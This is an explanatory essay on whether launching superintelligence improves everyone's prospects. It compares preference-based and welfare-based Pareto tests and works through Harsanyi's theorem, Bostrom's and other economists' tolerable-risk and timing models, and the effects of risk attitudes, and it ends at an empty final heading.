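# Preference-based and welfare-based tests of whether risky AI improves everyone's prospects

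## Two meanings of "better prospects for everyone"

Superintelligence is AI that would outperform people at almost every intellectual task. It might escape human control and kill everyone now alive, or it might let them live for centuries by finding cures for most diseases and for ageing. Developing it more slowly may be safer, but many people will die before any cure arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, old age and other causes.

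Bostrom likens humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who must decide whether to have a bypass. The operation may kill the patient. Without it, the risk of dying on any one day is small, but it accumulates. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, judging each option by what it does for people who exist anyway and leaving out the value of creating new people. On his simplest calculation, launching superintelligence now gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it, so long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

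Even if that calculation is right, it doesn't settle whether a launch would improve everyone's prospects, because "better prospects for everyone" has two possible meanings. It might mean that each person would prefer the launch, given their own values and attitude to risk, or it might mean that the launch raises each person's expected welfare as a theorist calculates it. These can differ, since a patient can understand that an operation would raise her life expectancy and still decline it. (Tolerance for risk comes first in Bostrom's own list of what the patient's decision depends on.) The economist Edward Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, describes welfare as a cluster of related concepts and notes that one can care about a policy's effect on both people's subjective preferences and their objective interests.

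### Basic terms

A prospect is the list of outcomes a person might get from an option, each with its probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give the example of walking to work when rain and sunshine are equally likely. Taking an umbrella gives you the prospect of staying dry for sure, while leaving it at home gives you equal chances of getting wet and staying dry.

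Economists can judge a prospect ex ante, by the chances each person faces before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by the outcomes themselves. Leaving the umbrella at home when there is a 1% chance of rain is sensible ex ante but a mistake ex post if it rains.

A prospect's expected welfare is the average welfare of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of ten units of welfare or none has an expected welfare of five.

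A person's risk attitude is how much more or less a gamble is worth to them than its expected value. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) defines the three standard attitudes in terms of welfare. Given a choice between five units of welfare for certain and an even chance of ten or none, a risk-neutral person is indifferent, a risk-averse person takes the five, and a risk-seeking person takes the gamble.

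An ex ante Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person's prospect better and nobody's worse. For example, a vaccine that cuts every villager's chance of dying this year is an ex ante Pareto improvement, even if one villager later dies from a rare reaction to it.

That last definition leans on the word "better" without explaining it. The two tests are two ways of filling it in.

### The tests

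Let A be the launch, B the slower path, and i any person whom the choice affects. On the preference-based test, A is better for i than B if and only if i prefers A to B:

$$A \succ_i B$$

On the welfare-based test, A is better for i than B if and only if

$$\sum_s p(s)\,w_i(A,s) \;>\; \sum_s p(s)\,w_i(B,s)$$

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "the system turns out to be controllable", p(s) is its probability, and w_i(A,s) is how well off person i ends up if the choice is A and the state is s. Under either test, A is an ex ante Pareto improvement on B if A is better for at least one person and B is better for nobody.

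The first formula contains no probabilities or welfare numbers. It uses person i's own ranking, which already reflects what i believes about the odds, how much i values a long life, and how i feels about gambling. In the second formula, a theorist supplies the probabilities p, perhaps from a survey of experts, and the welfare numbers w, perhaps by counting quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good the person's health or life is in them. The theorist also implicitly supplies an attitude to risk, because multiplying welfare by probability and adding up the results assumes risk neutrality.

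The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose Ana is certain to live 40 more good years on the slower path, while the launch gives her an even chance of dying at once or living 100 more good years. If each good year counts as one unit of welfare, the launch has an expected welfare of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50, against 40 for the slower path, so it is better for her on the welfare-based test. But Ana prefers the slower path, so the launch is worse for her on the preference-based test. If everybody were like Ana, the launch would be an ex ante Pareto improvement on the slower path in the welfare-based sense, and the slower path would be an ex ante Pareto improvement on the launch in the preference-based sense. Two people could therefore agree that we should do what is better for everyone and still demand opposite policies.

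### Four places where the tests part

Why does Ana prefer the slower path? The example leaves it open, and a theorist who wants to argue with her needs to know.

She may disagree about the probabilities. If she thinks the launch has a 70% chance of killing her, she estimates its expected welfare at 30, using the theorist's method with a different p. Evidence about AI could in principle settle that dispute.

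Ana may disagree about what is good for her. Suppose she accepts the even odds but doubts that so long a life would stay interesting, and counts each year after the sixtieth as worth a quarter of an ordinary one. A hundred years are then worth 70 units to her, and half of that is 35. Whether a theorist can overrule her depends on what welfare is. The philosopher John Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, contrasts hedonism, on which a person's wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, with what he calls preferencism, on which one state of affairs is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. A hedonist can tell Ana that she is wrong about the value of year 61, while a preferencist has less basis for saying so. Broome adds, though, that few writers defend preferencism about people's actual preferences, which may be hasty or rest on bad information. Most use the preferences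 a person would have if she were rational and well informed.

Or she may accept both the odds and the welfare numbers, agree that 50 is more than 40, and still refuse to risk 40 certain years on a coin toss. This is a difference in attitude to risk, and no new fact about AI or long lives would remove it. Cibinel builds his whole argument on cases of this kind. He concedes that people's shared preference may be open to challenge when it rests on false beliefs, thin evidence, a mistaken idea of their own good, or irrationality. He sets these problems aside by assuming that everyone has the same evidence, knows what is good for them and chooses coherently. Under those assumptions, he thinks, the principle that we should not choose what everyone disprefers becomes very hard to resist.

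The remaining possibility is that Ana is thinking about other people. She might gladly take the gamble if it risked only her own life, as surgery does, but a launch would also risk her daughter's. Cibinel excludes such motives by counting only self-interested preferences in social choice, but a person answering an opinion poll can take other people into account. The line between concern for others and a view about her own good also depends on one's theory of welfare. In Broome's example, a parent may prefer that their children prosper after the parent's death. Fulfilling that preference gives the parent no feeling of satisfaction, because the parent is dead. A preferencist can still count it as a gain in the parent's welfare, but a hedonist can't.

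People can also agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. Suppose Ben thinks the launch has only a 10% chance of killing him but sees no value in living past 40 more years, so the launch is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 to him. Carla values all 100 years but puts the chance of death at 70%, so it is worth 30 to her. Both prefer the slower path, which is worth 40. Yet if they split the difference on both questions, they would put the chance of death at 40% and the value of success at 70, making the launch worth 42, more than the slower path. Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that the Pareto principle is far too broad because it applies to these cases as well as to those where people also agree on their reasons. A poll in which everyone preferred slower AI would satisfy the preference-based test whether or not people agreed on their reasons.

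### Harsanyi's theorem and its two readings

The distinction between the tests arose from a long debate over a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem relies on expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. If a person's ranking of prospects meets certain consistency conditions, one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person ranks prospects by the probability-weighted sum of their outcomes' utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this in the 1940s.

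Harsanyi's theorem has three premises. Each individual's ranking of prospects meets the conditions of expected utility theory. So does society's ranking. And if one prospect ranks at least as high as another for everyone, and higher for someone, society ranks it higher too; if the two rank equally for everyone, they rank equally for society. It follows, in the form that Mongin and Pivato give in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, that society's ranking of any prospect x goes by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

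$$W(x) = a_1U_1(x) + \dots + a_nU_n(x) + b$$

with every weight a positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example to explain where the addition comes from. Ann and Bob each have a fruit they like, and both dislike coconuts. In one prospect, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get a coconut. In another, exactly one of them gets the liked fruit, and the coin decides who. Ann and Bob each have the same even chance of getting the fruit they like in both prospects, so by the third premise the two prospects are equally good. The value of both getting the liked fruit plus the value of both getting a coconut must therefore equal the value of only Ann getting hers plus the value of only Bob getting his. If both getting a coconut counts as zero, the value of both getting the liked fruit is the sum of the values of only Ann and only Bob getting it.

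The same step has an uncomfortable implication for AI. If people care only about their own risk, the third premise implies that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a random tenth of humanity. Anyone who thinks the first is much worse disagrees with the ex ante Pareto idea itself, whether "better" is defined by preferences or by welfare.

For Harsanyi, one prospect ranks higher than another for a person if that person prefers it. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, remarks that most commentators have followed him, but that one can equally read the rankings as rankings of what is better for each person. The two readings coincide if a person's good consists in the satisfaction of her preferences. Otherwise they give different theorems, although the mathematics is the same.

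Broome has argued hardest for this distinction. Under the Pareto principle proper, one option is better than another if someone prefers it and nobody has the opposite preference. Under what Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, calls the principle of personal good, a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone. He accepts that the second principle is very plausible on its face. In *Weighing goods* (1991), he calls the first "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it ties what people prefer to what is good. He thinks a principle should link either people's preferences with what ought to come about, as a democratic principle does, or each person's good with the general good. If he is right, a universal preference for slower AI could be a strong reason to go slower, but concluding that going slower is better would require a further premise.

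Broome argues in *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?* (2008) that a theorist cannot avoid the problem by building the whole notion of good out of preferences. If good depends on preferences, something other than preferences has to determine how it depends on them, because appealing to further preferences only raises the same question again.

### Utility, welfare and Bernoulli's hypothesis

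Harsanyi took the utilities in his sum to measure welfare, so he believed he had given an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s, and John Weymark later developed the objection. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), economists had acclaimed the theorem as pathbreaking before the objection, but Sen judged it hardly relevant to ethics.

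The point is about what the numbers mean. Mongin and Pivato illustrate it with a person who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $500. By the definition of utility, ½U(1000) + ½U(0) is then greater than U(500), which rearranges to

$$U(1000) - U(500) > U(500) - U(0)$$

This restates the choice we started with and doesn't show that the second $500 matters more to the person than the first. The cube of U would represent the same preferences equally well, though no longer through expected values, and could reverse the comparison of differences. Weymark (2004), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, makes the general claim that any increasing transformation of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is a satisfactory representation of the same preferences. So if we have an independent idea of how much welfare a person gets in each outcome, expected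 utility theory doesn't guarantee that utility is proportional to it.

Suppose Ana's utility is the square root of her welfare. Then the sure 40 years have a utility of about 6.3 and the launch has an expected utility of 5, so she prefers the slower path. This preference meets every condition of expected utility theory, even though it doesn't maximise her expected welfare.

The assumption that rules Ana out is Bernoulli's hypothesis: a rational, self-interested person always maximises expected welfare, and so is risk-neutral about welfare. The name is Broome's, after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have assumed something like it in 1738. Given the hypothesis, the two tests agree under fairly strict conditions. If person i is rational and self-interested, shares the theorist's probabilities p, and shares the theorist's view w_i of what is good for i, then

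$$A \succ_i B \iff \sum_s p(s)\,w_i(A,s) > \sum_s p(s)\,w_i(B,s)$$

If people share probabilities and values and are self-interested, three of the four differences between the preference-based and welfare-based tests disappear. The fourth comes from attitudes to risk, and Bernoulli's hypothesis removes it.

Broome finds the hypothesis that welfare is proportional to utility unattractive at first sight. It implies that a certain hour of something good is no better for a person than an even chance of two hours or none, and quite plausibly the certain hour is better. His partial defence starts from a case where a sure middling outcome is better for someone than an even gamble between a good outcome and a bad one. We might say that the possible loss counts for more than the possible gain, and that this is all we mean by calling it a bigger loss of welfare. On that measure, the hypothesis holds.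 Broome calls this defence weak on its own, since the gamble might be worse simply because risk to one's welfare is bad. Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it, because the same utilities used to weigh gains against losses within one life can also be used to weigh them between people.

Greaves goes further in Harsanyi's favour, arguing that words like "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity before decision theory, so there was no independent measure for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. He proposed a way to make a vague word precise, and she thinks the dispute with Sen and Weymark is mostly about semantics.

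Her defence does little to help someone who measures the benefits of a launch in life-years. If we define Ana's welfare by the gambles she would accept, the two tests cannot disagree about risk, but then 100 years are not worth two and a half times as much to her as 40, and the figure of 50 was wrong. If we define her welfare by counting good years, before asking her about any gamble, the figure is right, and her refusal is the kind of case Sen and Weymark had in mind. The theorist then needs a separate argument that Ana ought to be risk-neutral about years of life.

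## Calculations of expected life-years

If the theorist has that argument, the next question is how dangerous a launch could be and still improve people's prospects. Bostrom gives the fullest answer so far. In his models, even a launch with very high risk can improve them, though in some models the best choice is to wait for years.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence today, or never launch it. Bostrom estimates that without a launch, the average person would live 40 more years. He takes a global life expectancy at birth of about 73, subtracts the median age of the world's population, which is a little over 30, and rounds. For a successful launch, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would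 live for another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. Bostrom considers this estimate cautious, because a superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that now kill people in their twenties.

Let x be the catastrophe probability. A launch gives each person a 1 − x chance of 1,400 years and otherwise nothing, so it raises life expectancy if and only if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 0.971$$

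Here x is the chance that everyone dies, which may be lower than the chance that people lose control of the system. Bostrom thinks the tolerable probability of a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be even higher, because such a system might not kill everyone.

The general condition allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length:

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If the yearly risk of death stays constant at m, life expectancy is 1/m, so a person's expected quality-adjusted years are q₀/m₀ without the launch and q₁/m₁ after a successful one. The fraction in the formula is q₀/m₀ divided by q₁/m₁. If it is 1/20, the person can accept a risk of up to 95%.

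Bostrom works out the thresholds for two possible gains in life expectancy:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Quality of life unchanged | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row covers the possibility that ageing is hard to cure and people gain only 20 years. If life gets no better, the threshold drops by almost two thirds, but it is still high by most standards. A launch with a 30% chance of killing everyone would pass, because 0.7 × 60 = 42, which is more than 40.

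### Choosing a date

Launching is easier to justify against never launching than against waiting until the technology is safer. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) had already examined when humanity should take the risk, and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Binder added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk.

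Bostrom's timing model asks the selfish version of the question. The catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year as safety research advances. After t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). If g is 10%, r is about 0.105. A person's life expectancy, if the launch comes after t years, is

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

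The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that the person is still alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

To find the best date, think of someone deciding whether to wait a little longer when the catastrophe probability stands at p. For each year of waiting, p falls by about rp. She also gets an ordinary year of life, which is worth m₁, or 1/1,400, of the life she hopes for. Against that, she has a chance m₀ of dying during the year. This costs her the long life only if the launch would have gone well, so the cost is m₀(1 − p). The gains and the cost balance when rp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p), that is, when

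$$p=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

So the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to this level, and if it starts out lower, the best time is now. Setting p₀e^(−rt) equal to the critical level and solving for t gives Bostrom's formula:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left[\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right]$$

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and safety improving by 10% a year, the critical level is about 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, it has only a little way to fall:

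$$t^*=\frac{1}{0.105}\ln\frac{0.20}{0.186}\approx 0.7\text{ years}$$

If it starts at 50%, the best delay is much longer:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{0.105}\ln\frac{0.50}{0.186}\approx 9.4\text{ years}$$

The first delay, waiting eight months instead of launching at once, adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The second raises life expectancy as of today from 700 years to about 910. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during that wait, but the rest would face a risk of 19% instead of 50%. The welfare-based test can therefore favour slower AI without appealing to anyone's preferences or to future generations. But it doesn't favour waiting for safety in the everyday sense, because in both cases the launch still has nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

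The best delay also depends on the pace of safety research, and in an unexpected way. Take an initial risk of 50%. If safety improves by 90% a year, a wait of 1.7 years is enough. At 50% a year the best wait is 3.9 years, and at 10% it is 9.4. But at 1% a year the best choice is to launch immediately, because people would die of other causes faster than the technology became safer. A theorist who cannot tell whether safety is improving by 1% or 10% a year therefore cannot tell whether to launch today or in nine years. (Bostrom's table of delays seems to contain a slip for very high risks at the 1% rate. It gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95%, the same as for 80%, while his formula gives about 31.)

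The welfare-based case for speed depends mainly on a cure for ageing, which matters even more here than in the choice between now and never. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60, the same formula would give a delay of nearly 11 years for an initial risk of 20%, and 19.5 years for 50%.

### Discounting, quality of life and a late pause

Many economists give a benefit less weight the later it comes. Bostrom applies a discount rate of 3% a year, which reflects only a preference for having good things sooner. He then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life before it. The delays below are for the case where safety improves by 10% a year.

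| Initial catastrophe probability | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | With 3% discounting and doubled quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years |

Discounting lengthens the delays because most of the life-years gained from a launch are centuries away. At a 3% discount rate, an expected 1,400 years of life has a present value of about 33 years, and an expected 40 years has a present value of about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting lowers the maximum tolerable risk from 97% to about 44%.

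A better life after the launch favours an earlier launch, up to a point. With 3% discounting and safety improving by 10% a year, launching at once would be best only if the risk were below about 34%, even if life after the launch were infinitely good. A person who hopes for a much better life has a strong reason to hurry, but also a strong reason not to ruin her chance of getting it. If the difference in quality is big enough, discounting itself starts to favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon.

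Bostrom concludes that these adjustments shift the answer without overturning it. That seems fair if safety improves by 10% a year or more, but less so if it improves by 1% a year. At that slower rate, with an initial risk of 50%, adding 3% discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, and doubling the quality of life changes it back.

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate, so Bostrom also divides the future into two phases. In the first, nobody has built a system that could be launched, and safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. In the second, the system exists and its developers choose how long to hold it back. Researchers can now study the system itself, run it under tight restrictions and perhaps use its help. Bostrom assumes that safety improves very fast for the first weeks or months of this phase and fast for about another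 year, then slows down and eventually almost stops. With 3% discounting and mild aversion to risk, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

If the theorist can also choose the length of the first phase, it is often best to shorten it, because people die during both phases and a month spent just after the system exists adds more safety than a month spent before. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conclusion depends on the burst of progress at the start of the second phase, which he makes plausible but doesn't measure. Developers must also be able to stop once they have a working system, and Bostrom notes that a leading developer's lead over its rivals is currently a few months at most.

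In another version, people learn about the risk as they go. The system's initial risk is unknown, with seven values from 1% to 99% equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best launch time then depends on the test results, coming early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. On average, the delay is still short in most cases.

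Waiting would be less deadly if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Delaying the launch for 50 years might then make sense, because the added risk of dying during the wait would be lower than for a ten-year wait today. He thinks such quick gains are unlikely, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most people.

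Bostrom says that none of this by itself supports a particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the date, and a badly run pause could move development to less careful developers or into military programmes. It could also let computing hardware pile up, making progress more abrupt when the pause ends. In a note introducing the paper online, he adds that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at reducing the risk to humanity's whole future, and that the best timeline all things considered depends on factors he has left out.

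### Counting consumption as well as years

Bostrom's models measure a good outcome by the length and quality of life. Economists have more often asked how much risk is worth taking for faster growth, and their answers vary much more widely.

In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), running advanced AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. An imaginary planner who maximises total expected welfare decides how long to run it. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra money, so at some point the planner stops. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, the planner should continue until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption.

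How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula in which the welfare from consuming c is

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

with log c in place of the fraction when γ = 1. In that case every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer, and accepts a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling that even infinite consumption cannot break through. The planner now stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer, having accepted a total risk of about 4%. And if the AI carries a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%, the planner shouldn't start at all, for either value of γ.

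Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's. The planner takes a single risk of extinction at the start, and in return growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. In one variant, AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The highest tolerable risks are:

| | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth only | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Faster growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

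Longer life makes a large difference because, as Jones puts it, deaths from disease and deaths from a catastrophe are in the same units. In his model, extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the variant with longer lives and γ at 3, almost all of the tolerable risk comes from the added years. Bostrom's formula, with the same halving of the death rate and Jones's 1% discount rate, gives a tolerable risk of 25%, so Jones and Bostrom largely agree on how to weigh deaths from disease against deaths from a catastrophe. Bostrom reaches 97% because he assumes 1,400 years of life instead of 200 and, in his simplest model, doesn't discount.

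Jones published the final version of *The AI Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. Houlden (2024) extended the paper by adding the option of pausing. Houlden later found an error in the code behind the results on pauses. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, a pause is best in some cases.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower figures than Bostrom or Jones. Their planner chooses between 1.75% annual growth without AI that could replace all human labour and 30% with it. At a 3% discount rate, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if γ (their θ) is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. They prefer 1.5, since most studies of individual behaviour find values above 1.

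Two features of their model help to explain the low figures. First, AI brings growth but no extra years of life. They acknowledge that AI might reduce other extinction risks, which would favour the gamble, but point out that it might also increase them. Second, their welfare scale gives death the same value as life at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. With γ at 1.5, people today therefore already have more than 99% of the welfare that consumption could ever give them. A year of life is then worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Someone who finds so high a value implausible should expect the tolerable risk to be above 0.28%, though still far below 45%.

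Under the welfare-based test, the tolerable risk depends on AI's main benefit. It is a few percent or less if that benefit is wealth and extra wealth soon loses its value, but it can be very high if the benefit is a cure for ageing.

### The theorist's inputs

The theorist chooses every number in these models, including the probabilities. Bostrom runs his models for initial catastrophe risks from 1% to 99% and yearly safety progress from nothing to 99%, without estimating either, and says that some of these values may be unrealistically extreme. Expert estimates don't narrow the range of risks much. Growiec and Prettner quote estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone ranging from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill us all.

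Bostrom extrapolates the 1,400 years from the death rates of young adults today, and nobody has lived even a tenth that long. He also chooses the quality weights q₀ and q₁ and assumes that both are positive, so his models leave out any future in which people survive but would be better off dead. Someone who feared such a future could accept all his other numbers and still reject the thresholds.

The theorist must also decide how to combine different people's prospects. Growiec and Prettner describe three traditional options: adding up everyone's welfare, taking the average, or looking only at the worst-off person. Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born. As with Harsanyi's theorem, a 10% chance of extinction then counts as no worse than the death of a tenth of the population. Jones admits that this goes against many people's instincts.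 Bostrom in effect treats humanity as one average person with 40 years left.

An increase in average life expectancy need not be an ex ante Pareto improvement, because some people's life expectancy may fall. Launching AI now rather than never does quite well by that standard if everyone gets the new medicine. Even someone who can expect another 65 years gains expected life-years from an immediate launch as long as the probability of catastrophe is below about 95%.

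The launch date that is best on average can worsen some people's prospects. If the initial risk is 50% and safety improves by 10% a year, Bostrom's formulas put that date 9.4 years away. Applied to individuals, the same formulas imply that someone with 65 years left would do best to wait 13.4 years, and someone with 8 years left would do best to launch now. Compared with an immediate launch, waiting 9.4 years raises the younger person's life expectancy from 700 years to about 995 but cuts the older person's from 700 to about 360. Neither date is therefore an ex ante Pareto improvement on the other, even though both people are risk-neutral and accept every number in the model.

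Bostrom recognises this conflict, and says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Unequal access would add another conflict, even if the only choice were between launching now and never launching. Someone who could never afford the new treatments, and whose life didn't improve in other ways, would bear the risk of catastrophe without any benefit, so a launch would fail the welfare-based test for that person at any risk above zero, however large the average gain.

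## How a person's own attitude to risk changes the answer

Bostrom's thresholds and delays discussed so far assume that a person cares only about the average number of good years. Few people are that indifferent to risk. Bostrom expects few to accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them at once on tails, even if heads also brings $10,000 or an extra year of life. A risk-neutral person would accept with either bonus.

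How much this caution lowers the tolerable probability of catastrophe depends on the source of the caution, and most of all on how much a very long life is worth to the person.

### Two kinds of caution

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something than risk getting nothing.

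When the choice is between lifespans instead of sums of money, Alice may turn down the launch because she thinks 1,400 years are far less than 35 times as good as 40. Bob thinks they are exactly 35 times as good, but he may still not want to risk losing the 40 years to get them.

The usual formula for Alice's kind of caution, and the one Bostrom uses, is called constant relative risk aversion:

$$u(T)=\frac{T^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

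Here T is the number of years a person has left, and γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. If γ is 0, every year counts the same, and 1,400 years are 35 times as good as 40. At a γ of 0.26 they are 14 times as good, and at 0.9 only 1.4 times. The risk aversion is "relative" because only proportions matter. Someone with a γ of 0.26 needs a 60% chance of success to gamble 10 years for 20, and the same chance to gamble 100 for 200.

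If γ is 1 or more, immediate death has a utility of minus infinity, and the person would refuse any risk of it, however long the life on offer. (Jones's γ measured the falling value of extra consumption, not of extra years, and death had a finite value in his models. That is why his planner could accept some risk with a γ of 2.)

For Bob's kind of caution, Buchak proposes risk-weighted expected utility. If a gamble has a worse outcome and a better one, and the better one has probability p, its value is

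$$u(\text{worse}) + r(p)\,\big[u(\text{better})-u(\text{worse})\big]$$

Bob starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible gain, but he discounts the gain because it is uncertain. The risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, sets the discount. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance counts as 25%, so the coin toss for $100 is worth only $25 to Bob.

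With more than two outcomes, Bob works upwards from the worst. Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of killing him, a 40% chance of leaving him with his ordinary 40 years, and a 40% chance of giving him 1,400. He has an 80% chance of at least 40 years and a 40% chance of 1,360 more. With r(p) = p², the launch is worth

$$0.8^2\times 40+0.4^2\times 1360\approx 243 \text{ years}$$

to him, although it gives him 576 years on average. Bob isn't being pessimistic about the odds. Buchak describes r as neither a belief nor a desire but a measure of how a person goes about getting what they want, by securing a good minimum or by keeping a high maximum possible.

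Ana's possible reasons for refusing a launch include Alice's and Bob's. Alice disputes how much the extra years are worth, while Bob accepts the welfare numbers but is unwilling to take the gamble.

### How much risk each attitude allows

Take the simplest possible choice. A person can have 40 more years for certain, or a launch that gives exactly 1,400 years with probability 1 − x and immediate death with probability x. With Alice's formula, she accepts the launch if

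$$(1-x)\,1400^{\,1-\gamma} > 40^{\,1-\gamma},\quad\text{that is,}\quad x<1-\left(\tfrac{1}{35}\right)^{1-\gamma}$$

With r(p) = p², Bob accepts it if (1 − x)² × 1,400 is more than 40.

A third possibility is that the value of life levels off. Let u(T) = 1 − e^(−T/τ), so that the total value of a life approaches a ceiling of 1, faster for smaller τ. The next 40 years contain 86% of this maximum value if τ is 20 years, and 98% if τ is 10 years.

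The last column of the table gives the chance of success the same person would need before risking 40 years to get 80.

| Attitude | Calculation | Highest acceptable catastrophe probability | Chance of success needed to risk 40 years for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1 − 1/35 | 97% | 50% |
| γ = 0.26 | 1 − (1/35)^0.74 | 93% | 60% |
| γ = 0.9 | 1 − (1/35)^0.1 | 30% | 93% |
| Buchak's weighting, r(p) = p² | 1 − (1/35)^0.5 | 83% | 71% |
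| Value levels off, τ = 20 | e^(−2) | 13.5% | 88% |
| Value levels off, τ = 10 | e^(−4) | 2% | 98% |

Moderate caution of either kind barely changes the result. Someone who insists on a 60% or 70% chance of success before gambling to double her lifespan should still accept a launch that will probably kill her, because the prize is so large. But if the value of life levels off near a normal lifespan, the answer reverses for most of the risks people worry about. A launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes easily for the first four attitudes in the table and fails for the last two. A bigger prize wouldn't change that. If the launch offered a million years instead of 1,400, the threshold would rise to 99.9% for γ = 0.26 but stay at 13.5% for τ = 20.

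The table also shows that a person's everyday caution is a poor guide to this choice. Someone with a γ of 0.9 is more reluctant to gamble for a doubled lifespan than someone with a τ of 20, but accepts more than twice the risk for 1,400 years. What either of them should think about superintelligence depends on how much they value the ninth century of life, which a gamble between 40 and 80 years doesn't reveal.

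A single refusal also doesn't show which kind of caution a person has. A γ of 0.5 gives exactly the same two figures as Buchak's r(p) = p². The limits differ if everyone is first guaranteed 20 years and the choice is otherwise unchanged. Someone with a γ of 0.5 then accepts a risk of up to 90%, because losing no longer leaves her with nothing. Bob's limit under Buchak's function stays at 83%, because the guarantee doesn't change his chance of winning or the number of years at stake.

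These figures treat lifespans as certain. If people instead face a constant yearly risk of death, as in Bostrom's models, the first four thresholds don't change, but the last two rise to about 32% and 19%. They rise because an ordinary life might end next year anyway, so a person gives up less by gambling with it. Most people in their thirties can predict their lifespan better than a constant risk implies, so the right figures for them probably lie between the two sets.

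### Bostrom's own model of caution

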